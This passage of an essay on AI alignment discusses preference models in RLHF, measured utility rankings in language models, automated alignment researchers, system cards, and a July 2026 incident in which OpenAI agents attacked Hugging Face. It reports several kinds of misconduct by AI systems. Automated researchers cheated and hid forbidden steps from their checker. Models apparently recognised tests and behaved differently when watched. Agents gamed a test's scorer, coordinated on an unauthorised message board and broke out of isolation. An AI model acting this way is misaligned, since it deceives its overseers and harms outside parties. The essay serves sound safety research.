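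The model can be wrong about people. If raters choose A over B and B over C, each 73 per cent of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. They may not, because they might judge the first two pairs on accuracy and the third on length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can become circular when different attributes decide different comparisons, as they did for Tversky's employer.

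Raters' mistakes may not be random either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparisons as judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that raters may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong. If 60 per cent of raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the best fit gives the wrong answer a higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Hiring more raters would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

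Few people who use the formula take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complex process and "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". So the success of this kind of training is not evidence that people have a complete ranking.

Engineers can also train a model without assuming that preferences form a ranking. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three raters, each with consistent preferences, together prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, much like the housemates. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. An alternative method directly learns the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that no other beats on average.

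In this example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. A wins half of its comparisons with itself, two-thirds with B and one-third with C, so it wins half the time on average against this mixture. The same is true of B and C. A designer might reasonably prefer to find out why the raters disagree. But developers can use this method to train a system on human judgements without a transitive ranking, so the ordering claim is false if it means that training cannot work without one.

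### Which model of the rater fits people

The crude model of the rater matters more when people compare stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot at work. The usual model adds up the rewards in each clip, a sum called the partial return, and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this model against one based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible.

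Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination. It loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for the delivery, so its best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip, the van moves two squares closer. It has lost 2 points and can still gain 47, for a total of 45, so its regret (the shortfall from 45) is 0. In another, it moves two squares away. It has lost 2 points but can now gain only 43, for a total of 41, so its regret is 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips. Both van clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent will choose the first.

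Knox and colleagues taught people a game of this kind, in which the van had to reach its destination and avoid hitting a sheep. They told people what everything was worth in dollars, so they knew the true reward function, which an observer normally has to guess. They then collected 50 people's preferences between clips, 1,812 in total, and measured how well each model predicted them. The measure, called loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss back into a probability.

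| Model of the person | Loss | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin | 0.69 | 50% |
| Compares partial returns | 0.62 | 54% |
| Compares regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither is much better than chance. This is partly because some people said the two clips were equally good, and no model can score above 50 per cent on those answers.

Even so, both models were good enough for teaching the task. Knox and colleagues used each one to infer a reward function from the preferences, then worked out how a van would drive if it maximised that function. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly perfect driving. With 90 or fewer, the regret model led to it more often than the other model.

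The result for partial return, however, depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. One cause is that partial return cannot distinguish a cost of 1 per move from a payment of 1 per move. The difference adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so it cancels out when people compare them. The distinction matters because a van paid for every move would drive around forever and never deliver anything.

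These results support the weak form of the inference claim, because a wrong assumption about the rater can ruin what the system learns. They also suggest that the assumption need not be very accurate, at least in a simple game. Real tasks may require more accuracy. Knox and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred to hit the sheep, so their raters were probably more careful than most.

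Researchers can also influence raters to answer as the preference model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried showing people the regret or partial return of each clip, teaching them to judge by one or the other, and rewording the question. The first two methods brought people's answers close to the chosen model, while rewording worked only in some cases. When people applied their training to a new game, one group's answers no longer fitted the model it had learned, perhaps because the work was tiring. The methods leave people's goals unchanged and affect only how they report them. Researchers can therefore use them to meet the requirement of the inference claim without a theory of how people naturally think, provided they can instruct the raters.

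For most current language models, the choice between regret and partial return as models of raters' preferences makes little difference, because raters compare single answers, and for those the two give nearly the same predictions. The choice will matter more as developers train language models on long tasks with many steps.

An inaccurate model of the person already affects products that learn from behaviour. In Wolman (2025), *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research*, Knox says that designers tend to reuse the psychological model most common in their field without considering its accuracy. His example is the social media feed that assumes people click on whatever they value most. People also click because something tempts them or they don't know what it contains, so the feed fills with posts they later regret reading. The feed makes the same mistake as an assistant that concludes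 from a commuter's oversleeping that she would rather drive.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not avoid the problem of inconsistent preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single stable utility function, measured in dollars, can account for the numerical judgements that models make on a person's behalf, and reports that these judgements are not self-consistent.

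### Whether models have a ranking of their own

Definitions like Worley's compare a person's ordering with the AI's, so using them requires measuring what a model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

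They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*, and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P(x ≻ y)* = Φ((*μ(x)* − *μ(y)*) / √(*σ²(x)* + *σ²(y)*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model chooses the first with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

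Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. A model choosing at random between each pair would have them in a quarter of sets. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

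If these results are right, training can produce something close to a complete and transitive ordering that nobody wrote down. But the ordering is the model's, not the user's, and it may be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. So an ordering can be a useful target for training, even if alignment does not require one.

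The figure of ten lives to one could reflect only a slight preference. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country follows the curve *a* × ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. To take invented values, if *a* is 0.1 and the gap in *b* is 0.23, the rate is about ten to one, because *e*^2.3 is about 10. If the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, a model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time, or Φ(0.23).

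The measured ranking may also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral answer. A ranking appeared when the scale forced the model to choose. The paper concludes that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and do not reveal stable preferences. Forced choices caused a similar problem in the studies of people.

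A ranking can also be stable without affecting what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models have consistent rankings, with fitted utilities predicting an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best in a competition. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for.

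| What the researchers changed | How often the first version won |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is consistent with chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6. The others show that the models could do better or worse work on these tasks and that the judges could tell the difference. The models did worse work when success would pay for something harmful, so consequences sometimes affect how well they work.

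The experiment measured only the quality of writing. A model might still act on its ranking when it makes decisions, as the question about the painting suggests. But the result weakens the case for checking alignment by comparing rankings. Even a perfect match between a model's measured ranking and a user's would not show that the model acts on it, and a shocking ranking would not show that the model is dangerous. Anyone who defines alignment as agreement between rankings also has to show that the measured ranking guides the system's behaviour.

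### Reducing known failures by trial and error

The theory claim would be somewhat weaker if developers could reliably remove failures without understanding them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a system that does this almost entirely by trial and error. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the system's "researchers" ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

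The researchers chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, following disguised harmful requests, and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five AI agents read the published research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes, and looked at the model's scores. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

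The score for each test is the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result that the training closes. If a model gets 40 per cent before training and 70 per cent afterwards, training has closed half the gap. The system combines the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another scores zero overall. This discourages methods that only teach the model to pass one test.

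For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents never saw. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures that the human ideas covered, the best automated method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

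In a second study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten failures. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent.

None of this required a formal theory of intelligence or a ranking of human preferences. The tests supplied a standard for each failure, and the agents kept whatever worked, much as engineers improved steam engines before Carnot developed a theory of how they work. The result is direct evidence that people can reduce specified alignment failures without either a theory or a ranking of this kind.

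However, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap in comparison runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through a long period of further training on other tasks. They also warn that fixing one failure can make another worse.

The most important limit is that someone must first notice a failure and write a test for it. Chen and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of unknown and rare failures, which give the agents nothing to optimise. They found that when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. When the agents worked with several varied tests, behaviour also improved on a test they had never seen, but that test measured the same known failure. The experiment can therefore neither confirm nor refute Williams's claim, which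 concerns situations that nobody has described yet.

The automated researchers were sometimes misaligned themselves. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that checked their work. That program ran on the same model as the researchers, so the true figure may be higher if the two share blind spots.

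### Developers' reports on their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said that it had assessed an existing model, Claude Fable 5, as posing a "very low" alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic was reporting "increased uncertainty" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, after companies disclosed incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests.

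If the July assessment was roughly right, ordinary training had produced capable models that mostly behaved well. This is evidence against the strongest version of the theory claim, that no alignment is possible without a formal model of intelligence, but not against the claim that alignment without one is unreliable in new situations. A counterexample to Williams's claim would need reliable alignment, which a low estimate of risk does not establish. The estimate had also become less certain by September.

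A model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin", but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

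Outsiders have also questioned how much these tests can show. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* praises the card's honesty but raises three concerns. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but some of its reasoning may never be written down. The model may recognise tests more often than the developer thinks. The programs that judge its behaviour come largely from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

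The second concern can greatly affect the measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer would measure a failure rate of 0.4 per cent (0.2 × 2 per cent), a fifth of the true rate. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* claims only that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

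### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers later spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days.

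The agents were taking a test of cybersecurity skills. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating. About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, used the message board during the week of the incident.

This was a serious failure in a system trained without a formal theory of intelligence, so it fits the theory claim. It also fits Williams's claim that systems without the right structure will fail in unfamiliar situations. But it is weaker evidence for either claim than it looks, because at least two other explanations are plausible. Training may have rewarded the agents for high scores however they got them, which is the concern Byrnes raised about newer methods. Better security might also have kept the agents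 from reaching another company's systems, whatever they were inclined to do.

The agents' conduct also fits poorly with the loss of meaning that Williams expects. They pursued the same aim for days and worked together on it, which seems to require something like evaluation, modelling and adaptation. He could reply that their idea of "solving the task" had drifted into "getting a passing score". But they would behave the same way if training had taught them to value the score from the start, without any drift.

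At least one agent refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on LessWrong, quotes its reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious. If the agents all ran on the same model, a missing function cannot by itself explain why some joined in and this one did not. A difference in their circumstances must also have mattered, such as which messages each had read.

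The investigators could not determine the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would deal with its cause. METR expects a full investigation like this to take weeks or months. One LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms for the investigators' access and wanted neutral investigators to have powers like those of official plane crash investigators. The investigators say that, apart from what their report notes, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions.

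An experiment could help distinguish these explanations. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for any passing score and penalising the other whenever it cheated, then give both unfamiliar tests in a secure environment. If only the first copy cheated, the training target would be the better explanation. If both cheated, the penalty would have failed to carry over to new situations, as Williams would predict. To support his explanation in particular, developers would also have to add the function he thinks is missing and show that the cheating stopped.
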